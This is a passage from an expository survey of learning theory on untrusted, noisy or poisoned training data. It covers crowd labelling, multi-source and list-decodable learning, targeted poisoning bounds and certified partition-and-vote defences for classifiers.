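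The learner can retrain on the remaining labels, but they are no longer an independent sample, because the labels determined which teachers stayed. Dekel and Shamir therefore split the data in two and use each half to decide which teachers to remove from the other. They also suggest a cautious threshold for removal, equal to the classifier's error plus the crowd's average error. Estimating this threshold requires a small set of correctly labelled cases, which need not grow with the complexity of the problem.

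A test of the method used more than 8,000 pairs of a search query and a web address. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, judged whether each address was relevant to the query. Fifteen workers labelled each pair, and the majority answer was treated as correct. The learner saw only one of the 15 labels, chosen at random. Of the labels, 35% were wrong, and some of the 375 workers were right only about half the time, probably because they were scripts answering at random. Removing the workers with the most disagreements until half the data remained cut the share of wrong labels to 27%.

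To simulate teachers who each supplied fewer labels, Dekel and Shamir split the busiest workers' labels among several invented workers. The improvement was slightly smaller when a typical teacher supplied 14 labels, and clearly smaller but still visible with four. The test measured label quality rather than the accuracy of a retrained classifier, and nobody coordinated the false labels.

### Choosing whom to ask

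A learner that can question the crowd has more options. *Efficient PAC Learning from the Crowd* (Awasthi, Blum and colleagues, 2017) assumes that some rule in the class is always right, about 70% of labellers always follow it, and the others may answer in any way.

The obvious method is to ask several people about each case and take the majority answer. Every majority has to be right, because a fast learner designed for honest data may fail if even a few labels are wrong. For a 98% chance of getting all 10,000 cases right, a standard bound gives about 164 answers per case, and the number per case rises with the size of the dataset.

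Awasthi and colleagues save answers by concentrating on cases that a rough classifier gets wrong. For a target error of 1%, their method works as follows:

1. Collect many answers per case for a small set of cases, and train a classifier with an error of at most 5%.
2. Go through a larger set, asking one new person at a time about each case. Drop the case once most of its answers agree with the classifier, and keep it if that never happens within a set number of questions.
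3. Collect many answers for the kept cases and for some random ones. Train another classifier on a mixture of cases, half of which the original classifier gets wrong.
4. Train a third classifier on cases where the other two disagree, and let the three vote.

In step 2, a case the rough classifier gets right needs 2.5 answers on average, and a case it gets wrong has at least a 4/7 chance of being kept. If each classifier has an error of 5% on its own mixture of cases, the vote has an error of about 0.7%. For small enough target errors, the average number of answers per case doesn't grow with the dataset, and nobody has to answer more than one question. This settled Dekel and Shamir's open question of whether labelling and learning at the same time could make efficient learning possible.

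If reliable labellers are in the minority, the learner needs an expert who can answer a few questions correctly. Suppose only 10% of labellers are always right. When more than 97.5% of a large random group give the same answer, some of the reliable labellers must be among them, so the answer is correct. When the group is more divided, the learner asks the expert, and from then on uses only labellers who get that case right. Each test removes some of the unreliable labellers, and the learner needs at most 20 expert answers. If 40% of labellers are always right, one expert answer is enough.

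Colluding liars can't avoid these tests by agreeing on their answers, because the cases they lie about become the tests. This assumes that each labeller follows a fixed rule, because someone who could recognise a test might answer it correctly and lie elsewhere.

Awasthi and colleagues also consider crowds in which every labeller makes mistakes. If most labellers err on at most 5% of cases and the rest on at least 20%, two good labellers disagree on at most 10%, while a good one and a bad one disagree on at least 15%. If the learner links every pair who disagree on less than 12.5%, the largest linked group will consist of all the good labellers. Training on their labels is still a hard agnostic problem, because they too make some mistakes.

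### Comparing sources with trusted data

A hospital or a company may contribute thousands of examples, enough for the learner to assess the source as a whole. *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources*, by Nikola Konstantinov and Christoph Lampert, compares each source with a small trusted dataset by estimating their discrepancy. This is the largest difference, over all rules in the concept class, between a rule's error rate on the source and on the trusted data.

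If the true discrepancy is 2 percentage points, the rule with the lowest error on the source may look up to 2 points better there than it would on clean data, and the best rule for clean data may look up to 2 points worse. Training on the source therefore produces a rule at most 4 points worse than the best one, apart from sampling error. False examples do no harm if they don't affect how the rules compare.

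The learner gives source i a weight w_i, with the weights adding up to 1, and chooses them to minimise

Σ w_i D_i + λ√(Σ w_i²/m_i),

where D_i is the source's measured discrepancy and m_i its number of examples. The first term favours sources that resemble the trusted data, and the second favours using many examples. If λ is very large, the learner in effect pools everything. If λ is close to zero, all the weight goes to the source with the lowest discrepancy. With three sources of 1,000 examples each, discrepancies of 2, 2 and 40 points, and λ = 1, the two good sources get half the weight each and the third gets none.

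In Konstantinov and Lampert's experiments, this method did better than pooling all the data or using only the trusted set, whatever the type or amount of corruption. It works however many sources are bad, because it doesn't rely on a majority. But the trusted set must be large enough to measure the discrepancies. With 100 trusted examples, chance can easily shift a rule's measured error by several percentage points. The theory also assumes a fairly weak adversary, who chooses the distribution from which a bad source draws its examples but not the individual examples.

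### Comparing sources with each other

A learner without trusted data can compare the sources with one another, provided that more than half are honest. *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* (Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues, 2020) considers an adversary who can see all the data, know the learning algorithm and replace everything in a share η of the sources. The learner calculates the discrepancy between every pair of sources. It keeps each source whose discrepancy from at least half of the others is below a threshold, and trains on those it keeps.

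Honest sources pass because they draw examples from the same distribution and so resemble each other. Since corrupted sources are in the minority, a corrupted source can pass only if it resembles at least one honest source, and then training on it does little damage.

Suppose ten sources supply 1,000 examples each, and three of the sources are corrupt. One query makes up 30% of honest data, and its true label is yes. Each of the seven honest sources then has about 300 examples of it labelled yes, or about 2,100 in total. If each corrupt source supplies 700 examples of the query labelled no, the pooled set has about 2,100 of each label, and no learner can tell from it which label is right. A learner that knows which source each example came from can instead give each source one vote, and the correct label wins seven to three.

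The corrupt sources could make their lies less obvious, but they would still stand out if they deviated much more than honest sources do by chance. The share of an honest source's examples that concern this query varies by only about 1.4 percentage points, or 0.14 points with 100,000 examples per source. More data from each source therefore makes it harder for the adversary to lie unnoticed. When the data are pooled, however, the adversary can hide all the corrupt examples among the honest ones.

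The guarantee reflects this. With k honest sources of m examples each, the excess error is at most of order

1/√(km) + η/√m,

apart from logarithmic factors. This tends to zero as m grows, even though the share of corrupt data stays the same. For a learner that pools the sources, Konstantinov and colleagues proved that an adversary can, with a probability of more than 1 in 20, cause an error above η/(8(1 − η)), or 5.4% at η = 30%, however much data there are. The adversary in this proof can't choose which sources to corrupt, so the learner's advantage comes from knowing where each example came from.

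In the example with ten sources, the formula gives 2.1 percentage points, ignoring constants and logarithms. An honest source that used only its own 1,000 examples would get 3.2 points by the same calculation, so it benefits from joining the group even though three members are malicious. The learner doesn't need to know η. If nobody is malicious, the rate is the same as for ordinary pooled learning.

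Adding sources doesn't have the same effect as adding data to each one. With m examples per source, the adversary can sometimes force an error above η/(8m), no matter how many sources there are. If every source supplies only one example, knowing which source an example came from gives the learner no information beyond what is in the pooled data.

Jain and Orlitsky (2020), in *A General Method for Robust Learning from Batches*, study the cases between these extremes. Their example of the problem with single observations amounts to distinguishing a coin that always lands heads from one that lands heads 90% of the time. If each source reports one toss, an adversary who controls 10% of the sources can make the first coin look like the second by reporting tails. If each source reports 100 tosses, the learner can tell the coins apart. Nearly every honest report on the second coin contains some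 tails, while for the first coin only the adversary's reports, a tenth of the total, can contain any.

When a learner estimates how often different outcomes occur, the unavoidable error shrinks with the square root of the batch size. At η = 10%, the proven minimum error is 5% for single observations and 0.35% for batches of 100. Jain and Orlitsky developed a method that comes within a logarithmic factor of the best possible rate for η up to 40%, and extended it to classification.

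Computing time remains an obstacle. Finding the discrepancy requires searching through all the rules in the class, which may be as slow as ERM. Konstantinov and colleagues leave this time out of their analysis. Jain and Orlitsky have a fast algorithm for rules that output yes on a limited number of intervals of a line. *Efficiently Learning Structured Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (Chen, Li and Moitra, 2019) reduced the amount of data needed to estimate many common types of distribution over a large set of outcomes.

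All these comparisons become less reliable when honest sources differ. A children's hospital and an adult hospital may report very different data even when both are accurate, just as honest topic experts can look suspicious when compared with Dekel and Shamir's SVM. Konstantinov and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Mingda Qiao for honest sources that cover different cases but agree on the labels. A learner can still find a good rule for each source separately, but an adversary can prevent it from finding one rule that suits them all.

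### When most of the data are false

Suppose a search engine has to learn which of three links answers a query. It has 900 clicks, and the only guarantee is that at least 300 came from honest users, who all click the right link. A search optimiser controls the other 600 and sends 300 fake clicks to each wrong link, so all three links have 300 clicks.

Three explanations now fit the clicks equally well. The honest users may be those who clicked the first link, those who clicked the second, or those who clicked the third, with everyone else fake. Whichever link the engine chooses, it is wrong under two of the three explanations, and a random choice is right only a third of the time. Nine million clicks in the same proportions would not help the engine choose.

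The engine can still narrow down the answer. The right link must have at least 300 clicks, and no more than three links can have that many out of 900. Even with 1,000 candidate links, the engine could output a list of three that is guaranteed to contain the right one. One click from a user known to be honest would then identify it.

Balcan and colleagues introduced list-decodable learning in 2008, and Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant developed it for high-dimensional problems in *Learning from Untrusted Data* (2016). In their example of an unresolvable tie, half the data is honest and the other half is an exact copy shifted some distance away, so the learner cannot tell which half is honest. They also introduced semi-verified learning, in which the learner has a small trusted sample in addition to the large untrusted dataset.

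The number of trusted examples needed to choose a hypothesis from a list grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. Suppose one hypothesis has an error of 5% and all the others have errors of at least 35%. A learner tests them on trusted examples and accepts one that errs on less than 20%. It has a 98% chance of choosing correctly with about 140 examples for a list of ten, and 240 for a list of 1,000. Learning a complicated rule from trusted examples alone could take far more, because the number needed grows with the VC dimension.

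The connection also works in reverse. If five honest examples are enough to learn from, and a third of the dataset is honest, a random set of five is entirely honest about once in 243 tries. A learner can therefore draw several hundred random sets of five, learn a hypothesis from each, and output all the hypotheses as a list.

Charikar and colleagues' main algorithm produces much shorter lists. To estimate an average, it starts by giving every data point its own estimate, with a penalty that keeps the estimates close together. It then removes as outliers any points that pull their estimates far enough away to distort the whole group. False points that stay close to the genuine ones can't shift the result much. If a share a = 1 − η of the data is genuine, the list has about 1/a candidates, and at least one is within order √(log(2/a)/a) standard deviations of the true average.

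This distance doesn't depend on the number of dimensions. With a third of the data honest, the formula gives 2.3 standard deviations, not counting an unspecified constant. By comparison, a typical honest point in 10,000 dimensions is about 100 standard deviations from the average.

The results are much weaker for classification. Charikar and colleagues describe their bound for a linear classifier trained with logistic loss as essentially vacuous. It doesn't guarantee a loss below 0.69, which a classifier can achieve without using any data by giving every case a 50% chance of being yes.

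Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, showed that a longer list can contain a much more accurate answer. Earlier methods left an error of at least order √log(1/a), and no method could avoid this if the length of its list was limited to a fixed power of 1/a. Chen and colleagues proved that to guarantee a candidate within distance ε of the true average, the list needs a length of

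L = exp(C·log²(1/a)/ε²)

for some constant C, and that no learner can do with a substantially smaller exponent. The result assumes that the honest data follow a bell curve with the same known spread in every direction.

To choose from the list, the learner needs on the order of log(L)/ε² trusted points. With a third of the data honest, ε = 0.5 and all constants set to 1, the list has about 125 candidates and the learner needs about 20 trusted points. Learning from trusted points alone would take about 40,000 of them in 10,000 dimensions. However, greater accuracy requires a much longer list. At ε = 0.1, the same formula for the list's length gives about 10^52 candidates. The algorithm runs in polynomial time for fixed a and ε, but the exponents are too large for most practical uses.

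A single classifier can still be enough if most of the added examples happen to be correct. Klivans and colleagues proved a guarantee of this kind for heavily contaminated training sets and showed that it is close to the best possible. If a third of the examples are clean and the best rule contradicts 5% of the whole training set, the guarantee limits the error to 15% + ε. No learner can guarantee an error below 7.5% in this case, even if some rule in the class fits the clean data perfectly. If the class contains every possible rule on a finite set of cases, no learner can guarantee an error below 15%. The contradicted examples could all be clean, which would make them 15% of the clean part, and the learner cannot tell whether they are.

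## An adversary who knows which case will be tested

A loan applicant who can tamper with a bank's training data cares only about getting his own application approved, so a low overall error doesn't protect the bank from him. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) uses this example to introduce an adversary who knows the test case before corrupting the training set.

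Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, describe the contest in five steps:

1. The adversary chooses the distribution from which cases and labels come.
2. Chance draws m training examples and one test example from it, all independently.
3. The adversary looks at all of them and replaces up to ηm of the training examples.
4. The learner receives the altered training set, without knowing the test case, and outputs a hypothesis.
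5. The learner succeeds if the hypothesis labels the test case correctly.

Under nasty noise, the adversary must choose its replacements before the test case is drawn at random, whereas a targeted adversary can choose different replacements for each test case. The targeted error is the probability that at least one permitted set of replacements makes the hypothesis wrong on the test case. It therefore includes every test case on which the adversary could cause an error, even if no single set of replacements would cause all of those errors.

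*On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) assumes a weaker attacker, who can change only labels and knows that the learner will output a linear classifier but not how the learner trains it.

### Spending the whole budget on one case

Suppose a search engine must decide, for each of 50 queries, whether a certain link answers it. The queries are equally common, and the answer for one gives no information about the others. The engine has 10,000 training examples, 200 for each query, and honest labels are always right. An adversary with η = 1% can replace 100 examples.

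To raise the overall error, the adversary can reverse half the labels for one query. The engine then has 100 yes labels and 100 no labels for that query and can only guess. One query is 2% of the traffic, so the overall error rises by at most 2 percentage points.

A targeted adversary first learns which query the test will use, then reverses half of that query's labels. It can do this for any of the 50 queries, so the engine's targeted error is 50%.

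The VC dimension d is 50 here, because the engine's rules can label the 50 queries in every possible way. The targeted error equals dη. With fewer queries, the adversary needs some of them to be rare. If nine queries each make up 2% of the traffic and a tenth makes up the other 82%, the adversary can spoil any of the nine. Together the nine make up 18% of the traffic, and the engine guesses wrong on half of that, so the targeted error is 9%, close to dη = 10%. For untargeted attacks, the lower bounds on error that Blanc and others proved depend on η but do not grow with d.

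### A budget that grows more slowly than the data

In *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning*, Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021) first considered an adversary whose share of the training set shrinks as the set grows. They proved that in the realizable setting, every PAC-learnable class remains learnable against such an adversary.

Their simplest learner discards almost all the data. If the adversary can replace b of the m examples, the learner trains on only √(m/b) of them, chosen at random. If b = √m and there are a million examples, the adversary replaces 1,000, the learner keeps about 32, and the chance that any of those is poisoned is about 3%. With 100 million examples, the adversary replaces 10,000, the learner keeps 100, and the chance falls to 1%. So as the data grow, the learner trains on more examples with a lower risk of poisoning. But if b were always 1%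 of m, the learner would keep ten examples no matter how large the training set was.

An adversary who could foresee the random draw would replace exactly the examples the learner was going to use. Against this adversary, Gao and colleagues split the data into √(mb) parts, train a rule on each and take a majority vote. With m = 100 million examples and b = 10,000 replacements, that makes a million parts of 100 examples each, and the adversary can alter at most 1% of the parts. The size of the majority also gives a minimum number of replacements needed to change the answer, so the learner can certify single predictions.

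The learner's prospects are much worse if the adversary controls a constant share of the data, however small. Gao and colleagues proved this for linear classifiers in three dimensions whose boundary passes through the origin. Suppose the cases lie on two horizontal circles of the same size, one above the origin and one an equal distance below it. Cases on the upper circle are labelled yes and those on the lower circle no, so the true boundary is the horizontal plane halfway between them.

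The adversary picks a short arc of the upper circle around the test case, together with the arc directly opposite on the lower circle, and flips every label on both. At η = 1%, the two arcs together can hold about 0.67% of the cases. A steeply tilted plane through the origin cuts off exactly these two arcs, so it fits every label in the altered training set. The training set looks exactly like an honest one for which the tilted plane is the true boundary. A learner that becomes arbitrarily accurate on honest data must therefore learn the tilted plane, and so mislabels the test case. The adversary can do this wherever the test case lies, so the targeted error approaches 100% as the training set grows. If the learner may output rules other than planes, the adversary shifts the arcs by a random amount so that the learner can't guess where their centres are.

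High dimensions help the adversary when the learner must output a linear classifier. Gao and colleagues showed that when the cases are spread evenly over a sphere in n dimensions, such a learner can succeed only if the adversary's budget is small compared with m/√n. Most points on a high-dimensional sphere lie close to the boundary, so tilting the boundary slightly is enough to move it past the test case.

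Gao and colleagues also attacked nearest-neighbour classifiers, logistic regression and two kinds of neural network on real datasets. The methods with the highest ordinary accuracy, such as convolutional neural networks, tended to be the easiest to attack. They suggest that complex models fit the training data, including the poison, more closely. Dropout and L2 regularisation, two common ways to discourage such close fitting, did not help.

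### A vote among small samples

Hanneke and colleagues determined the best possible targeted error at a constant poisoning rate. In the realizable setting it is of order dη.

Their learner also takes a vote, but η determines the size of the parts. It splits the m training examples into about 7ηm parts of at least 1/(7η) examples each, trains a rule on each part and gives the majority answer. With 100,000 examples and η = 0.1%, there are 700 parts of about 143 examples. The adversary can replace 100 examples, so it can corrupt at most 100 parts, or one in seven.

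The learner trains each rule with the one-inclusion graph algorithm, published in 1994, whose average error after training on s honest examples is at most d/(s + 1). Each rule's average error before the attack is therefore at most 7dη. A test case counts as lost in the proof if at least a sixth of the rules are wrong on it before the attack. The share of such cases is at most six times the average error, or 42dη. On any other case, fewer than a sixth of the rules are wrong before the attack and the adversary can corrupt at most another sixth, so fewer than a third are wrong in total and the majority is right.

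For d = 2 and η = 0.1%, the bound is 8.4%. More data doesn't lower it, because the learner uses additional examples to make more parts rather than larger ones. Larger parts would produce better rules but fewer votes, and the adversary could corrupt a larger share of those votes.

The learner is deterministic, and the bound holds even if the adversary knows everything about it. Hanneke and colleagues also proved that no learner can guarantee an error below dη/32 or 1%, whichever is smaller, even if it makes random choices that the adversary can't see. The two bounds differ by a factor of more than 1,300. At η = 1%, the upper bound already exceeds 100% for d = 3, so the result establishes how the error grows with d and η but gives a poor estimate of its size.

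The upper bound is also consistent with the example of the two circles, where d is only 3 and the adversary wins at any constant rate. The voting learner avoids that defeat by giving up some accuracy on honest data. At η = 1%, each part holds about 14 examples, and fewer than 10% of the parts contain any example from the two altered arcs. The altered labels are therefore outvoted, and the attack fails. But genuine labels on the arcs would be outvoted too, however much data the learner had. A learner can resist targeted poisoning at a constant rate only if it also misses real patterns about as rare as the poison could be.

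A majority vote of linear classifiers is usually not linear, which makes it harder to interpret and slower to use. For users who need a single linear rule, Hanneke and colleagues give a variant with an error of at most 20d³η. They leave open whether the cubic dependence on d is necessary.

### When honest labels disagree

These results are for the realizable setting. In the agnostic setting, the adversary can exploit honest labels that are almost evenly split.

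In the search-engine example, an adversary with η = 0.1% can change only ten of the 200 labels for a query. If the honest labels are all yes, the majority is still 190 to 10. But if honest users are evenly divided about the link, each label is like the toss of a fair coin. The number of yes labels then typically varies by about seven from one training set to another, and by changing ten labels the adversary can make the majority disagree with the test label about 91% of the time.

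Hanneke and colleagues study this as a game with a single coin. The learner sees m tosses and must predict one more. The adversary knows the result of that extra toss and can change up to ηm of the tosses the learner sees. The learner's excess error is how much more often it errs than a predictor who knows the coin's bias and always picks the more likely side.

With 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, the number of heads has a standard deviation of 50. An adversary with η = 1% can shift it by 100, or two standard deviations. If the learner predicts the majority, the adversary can make it wrong about 98% of the time, whereas the best prediction on clean data is wrong 50% of the time. More data makes this worse. With a million tosses, the standard deviation is 500, so the adversary can get the same result by changing 1,000 tosses, or 0.1% of them.

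Every deterministic learner has this weakness, whether or not it follows the majority. It must predict tails after seeing only tails and heads after seeing only heads, or it would fail on a coin that always lands the same way. Its chance of predicting heads varies continuously with the coin's bias, so at some bias that chance is exactly 50%. If the adversary chooses a coin with that bias, a theorem by Michel Talagrand implies that almost every training set is within a small multiple of √m changes of one that leads to the opposite prediction. The adversary can therefore force either prediction nearly every time.

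A deterministic learner can still do well if honest labels rarely conflict. Hanneke and colleagues proved that a version of their vote has a targeted error of at most a constant times the best rule's error, plus a term of order dη. If the best rule is wrong on 0.1% of cases, an error rate several times higher is still tolerable. If the labels are fair coin flips, the best rule is wrong half the time and the bound is too large to be useful.

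### Choosing a rule at random

Hanneke and colleagues left open whether randomised learners could do better. Chornomaz and colleagues proved that they can, with an excess error of order √(dη), apart from logarithmic factors.

For the coin, the learner can predict the majority of a small random sample of tosses, such as 101 of the 10,000. The adversary's 100 changes reduce the share of tosses that match the test result from 50% to 49%. The majority of the 101 is then wrong about 58% of the time, compared with 98% for the majority of all 10,000.

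The sample must be neither too large nor too small. With k tosses, the poison adds an error of order η√k, because even a slight tilt shows up more reliably in a larger sample. Chance adds an error of order 1/√k, because a small sample may be misleading about a coin that really is slightly biased. Both errors are of order √η when k = 1/η.

This method doesn't carry over to every concept class. A majority of coin tosses seldom depends on one or two of them, but an ordinary learner trained on a small sample may output a very different rule if a single example changes. Chornomaz and colleagues therefore make the choice of rule itself random. For a class of N rules, their learner chooses rule h with probability proportional to

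exp(−βL(h)), where β = √(ln N/η)

and L(h) is the share of training examples that h gets wrong. Rules with few errors are the most likely, but no rule has a probability of zero.

If N = 1,000 and η = 0.01%, then β ≈ 263, and a rule whose training error is one percentage point higher is about 14 times less likely to be chosen. On average, the chosen rule's training error exceeds the lowest in the class by at most (ln N)/β, or 2.6 percentage points.

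The adversary can change each rule's training error by at most η. This changes the rule's weight, exp(−βL(h)), and the sum of all the weights by a factor of at most e^(βη) each. The probability of each rule therefore changes by a factor of at most e^(2βη), or 1.054 in the example. This limit applies to the chance of a right answer as well as a wrong one, so the adversary can add at most about 2.6 percentage points to the chance of a wrong answer. With a large training set, this brings the total excess error to a little over 5 points.

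A larger β favours the best rules more strongly but makes the choice more sensitive to poison. Setting β = √(ln N/η) makes these two sources of error equal, at √(η ln N) each.

If the class is infinite, the learner first reduces it to a finite list. It draws about √(d/(4η)) examples at random, ignores their labels, and keeps one rule for each way the class can label them. For d = 10 and η = 0.01%, it draws 158 examples, and the chance that any of them is poisoned is at most about 3%. The learner then makes its random choice from the list, measuring the errors on a separate half of the training set. The logarithm of the list's length is roughly proportional to d, so √(η ln N) becomes √(dη).

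The list may contain as many as 2 × 10^16 rules in this example, so the method is far from practical. Chornomaz and colleagues ignore computing time and study only how accurately a learner can predict from the data. Their proven bound on the excess error also has large constants. It is 36√(dη)·ln(e/(dη)), which is below 100% only if dη is less than about four in a million.

### The link with differential privacy

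The formula for choosing a rule comes from differential privacy, where it is called the exponential mechanism. An algorithm is differentially private if changing any one person's record changes the probability of every possible output by at most a small factor. Someone who sees the output can then infer very little about any individual in the data.

A learner that hardly responds to one training example can't respond strongly to a few. In the example with 1,000 rules, suppose the training set has a million examples. Changing one of them alters the probability of each rule by at most 0.053%. The adversary can change 100 at η = 0.01%, which compounds to at most 5.4%, the same limit as before. Privacy researchers call this kind of guarantee "group privacy" when it covers several examples. It weakens as the group grows, so it protects a learner only against a small share of poison.

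### Why no learner can do better

The argument for the lower bound also starts with the coin. Suppose η = 1%, and let F(p) be the probability that the learner predicts heads after training on clean tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability p. A learner that does well on clean data should nearly always predict tails at p = 40% and heads at p = 60%. F(p) must therefore rise from near 0 to near 1 between these two points.

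If the interval is divided into ten steps of 2 percentage points, F must rise by about 10 points or more in at least one of them. The adversary chooses a coin whose bias lies in the middle of that step. If the test toss is heads, the adversary changes about 1% of the training tosses so that they look like tosses from a coin at the lower end of the step. If it is tails, the adversary makes them look like tosses from a coin at the upper end. The learner is then less likely to predict heads when the test toss is heads and more likely to do so when it is tails, which raises its error by about 5 points.

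In general, F has to rise across an interval of width 2√η, which contains 1/√η steps of width 2η, so F rises by order √η in some step. A learner does best by spreading the rise evenly over the interval, as a majority of about 1/η random tosses roughly does. A deterministic majority of all the tosses makes almost the entire rise in one place, and the adversary chooses a coin there.

For a class of VC dimension d, Chornomaz and colleagues use d coins, each of which supplies about m/d of the training tosses. An adversary who knows which coin will be tested can use its whole budget on that coin and change a share dη of that coin's tosses. Replacing η with dη in the argument for one coin gives an excess error of order √(dη).

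If the coins' biases followed a pattern, the learner might still learn something about one coin from the others. The adversary prevents this by drawing each bias independently from a distribution that is hard for every learner. The proven lower bound on the error is √(dη)/36 for training sets above a certain size. Chornomaz and colleagues also showed that more data cannot eventually overcome the attack, because for every learner there is one fixed distribution on which the adversary can force an error of this order at infinitely many training set sizes.

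For d = 10 and η = 0.1%, dη is 1% and √(dη) is 10%, so a small amount of targeted poison can do far more damage when the honest labels conflict.

### Coin tosses that the adversary can see

A randomised learner's guarantee can depend on keeping its random choices secret. Researchers distinguish private randomness, which the adversary can't see, from public randomness, which it sees before it corrupts the data. A learner that predicts the majority label of 101 randomly chosen training examples needs private randomness, because an adversary who knows which 101 the learner will use can change 100 of them.

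Chornomaz and colleagues found a way to make any learner's guarantee hold under public randomness too. For each case, the new learner calculates the probability that the original learner would answer yes. It draws a single random number r between 0 and 1, and answers yes if r is no greater than that probability.

Suppose the probability of yes is 60% on the honest training set and the adversary can lower it to 57%. The learner answers yes if r is 0.3 and no if r is 0.9, whatever the adversary does. The adversary can change the answer only if r falls between 0.57 and 0.60, which happens 3% of the time. Overall, the learner answers yes with probability 57%, just as it would if the adversary couldn't see r.

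Once r is known, the learner is deterministic, and some distribution of cases would defeat it. But the adversary has to choose the distribution before the learner draws r. The bank's applicants, for example, do not change when someone discovers the random number in its software.

### Adversaries who add only correct examples

Knowing the test case also helps an adversary who never supplies a false label. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, in *Learning under p-Tampering Attacks*, study an adversary who may replace each training example with independent probability p, but only with another correctly labelled one. In the realizable setting, such an adversary can't prevent PAC learning if the test case is random. If it knows the test case, it can raise the chance that the learner gets that case wrong from μ to at least

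μ + pμ(1 − μ)/(1 − p + pμ).

For p = 10%, the attack raises the learner's error rate on a case from 10% to about 11%. The increase is modest, and there is none if the learner was certain to be right. But the attack works against any learner, and checking the labels would not reveal it, because they are all correct. If the adversary can choose which examples to replace after seeing them, correctly labelled replacements can sometimes prevent learning even for random test cases.

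In *Learning with Monotone Adversarial Corruptions*, Larsen, Pabbaraju and Shetty (2026) consider an adversary who doesn't know the test case and can't remove anything. It sees the honest examples and adds others of its choice, all correctly labelled. Even correct data can do harm when an adversary chooses it. By adding as many examples as there were to begin with, the adversary can force the one-inclusion graph algorithm to have an expected error of 25%, even for a class of VC dimension 1.

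That algorithm's guarantee assumes that the test case is interchangeable with the training cases, which is no longer true once someone has selected some of them. The voting learner of Hanneke and colleagues uses the same algorithm but is unaffected, because their proof already counts every part that contains an altered example as lost. ERM is also safe, because the true rule still agrees with every example, and any rule that does so also fits the honest ones. Its expected error is at most of order (d/m)·ln(m/d), where m is the number of honest examples, no matter how many the adversary adds. Larsen and colleagues note that the problem becomes significantly harder if the additions can depend on the test case.

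## Splitting the data and taking a vote to certify a prediction

If each model in a vote learns from a separate part of the data, one poisoned example can affect only one vote. Gao et al. and Hanneke et al. used such votes to prove bounds on a learner's error against a targeted adversary. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) turned the idea into a practical defence for neural networks. The method gives each prediction a certificate, a number of poisoned examples that provably could not have changed it. The proof needs no assumption about the distribution of the clean data.

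The learner assigns each training example to one of k parts with a hash function, a fixed rule that depends only on the example itself. For images, Levine and Feizi added up the pixel values and took the remainder after dividing by k. Inserting or deleting an example therefore changes only one part. If the part depended on an image's place in the list, inserting one image at the front could move all the others and change every model. Training must also be repeatable, so that an unchanged part always produces the same model. To ensure this, Levine and Feizi sorted the images in each part and fixed the random seed.

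Suppose 250 models vote on a photograph, 160 for "cat" and 90 for "dog". An inserted example can spoil one model, and the worst it can do is switch that model's vote from cat to dog, which cuts the lead of 70 by two. After 34 switches, cat still leads by 126 to 124. The 35th makes it 125 all. So 34 inserted examples can't change the answer, and neither can 35 if ties go to cat. In general, the certificate is

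(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up − t) / 2, rounded down,

where t is 0 if the winner would win a tie and 1 if the runner-up would. With several rivals, the learner uses the one that gives the smallest result.

The learner can calculate this from the training set it has, even if that set is poisoned. If it differs from the clean set by at most 34 insertions and deletions, training on the clean set would have given the same answer. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because the altered version may belong to a different part. The guarantee holds even if the adversary aims every change at this one photograph.

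### The cost in accuracy

A certificate can't exceed k/2, so large certificates need many parts, but more parts leave fewer examples for each model. Levine and Feizi tested the method on handwritten digits (MNIST), German traffic signs, and small colour photographs of ten kinds of object (CIFAR-10). The median certificate in the table is the number of insertions and deletions at which half of all test images still have a correct, certified answer.

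| Images | Parts | Training images per part | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| Digits | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 784 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 392 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |
| Photographs | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| Photographs | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
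| Photographs | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |

Digits are easy enough to classify that a vote among models trained on 20 images each is usually right, and the certificate covers 0.8% of the training set. For the photographs, the certificate covers nine images out of 50,000. The vote is 70% accurate there, while ordinary networks trained on all the images already exceeded 90%. When the training set is split into 1,000 parts, the vote misclassifies more than half of the photographs, so there is no median certificate.

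The results are much better if the adversary can change only labels. All the models can then share a description of the images that a network learned from the whole unlabelled training set, and only the labels need to be split up. With 1,000 parts, this version classified 89% of the photographs correctly and had a median certificate of 392 flipped labels. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) extended the original method by using each example in several models, in a pattern that still limits how many votes each one can affect.

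The certificate also covers many backdoors, since an image with a trigger is just another test case. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) adds the condition that the trigger must not fool models trained on clean data. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) combines the vote with random noise added to the test image, to cover changes to that image that might fool clean models, and derives a joint certificate for MNIST and CIFAR-10. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, let the user specify how many training examples the adversary may alter, how far it may alter each one, and how far it may alter the test image. Their learner averages predictions over random samples of the training data, with noise added.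 A small attack barely changes the probabilities of the different noisy samples, so it can't move the average far.

### The lethal dose conjecture

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, conjectured a limit on every defence. If n is the smallest number of clean examples from which some learner usually gets a given test case right, the conjecture is that an adversary who inserts and removes on the order of N/n examples in a training set of N can make any learner do no better on that case than a random guess. The intuition is that with N/n poisoned examples in the set, a random sample of n contains one on average.

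If the conjecture is true, no defence can beat partition and vote by more than a constant factor, provided that the voters use the most data-efficient learner there is. Suppose n is 1,000 and N is 50,000, which makes 50 parts. If 70% of the models vote for the right class and the rest for one rival, the lead is 20 votes and the certificate is about 10. A training set ten times as large would allow ten times as many parts and a certificate of about 100.

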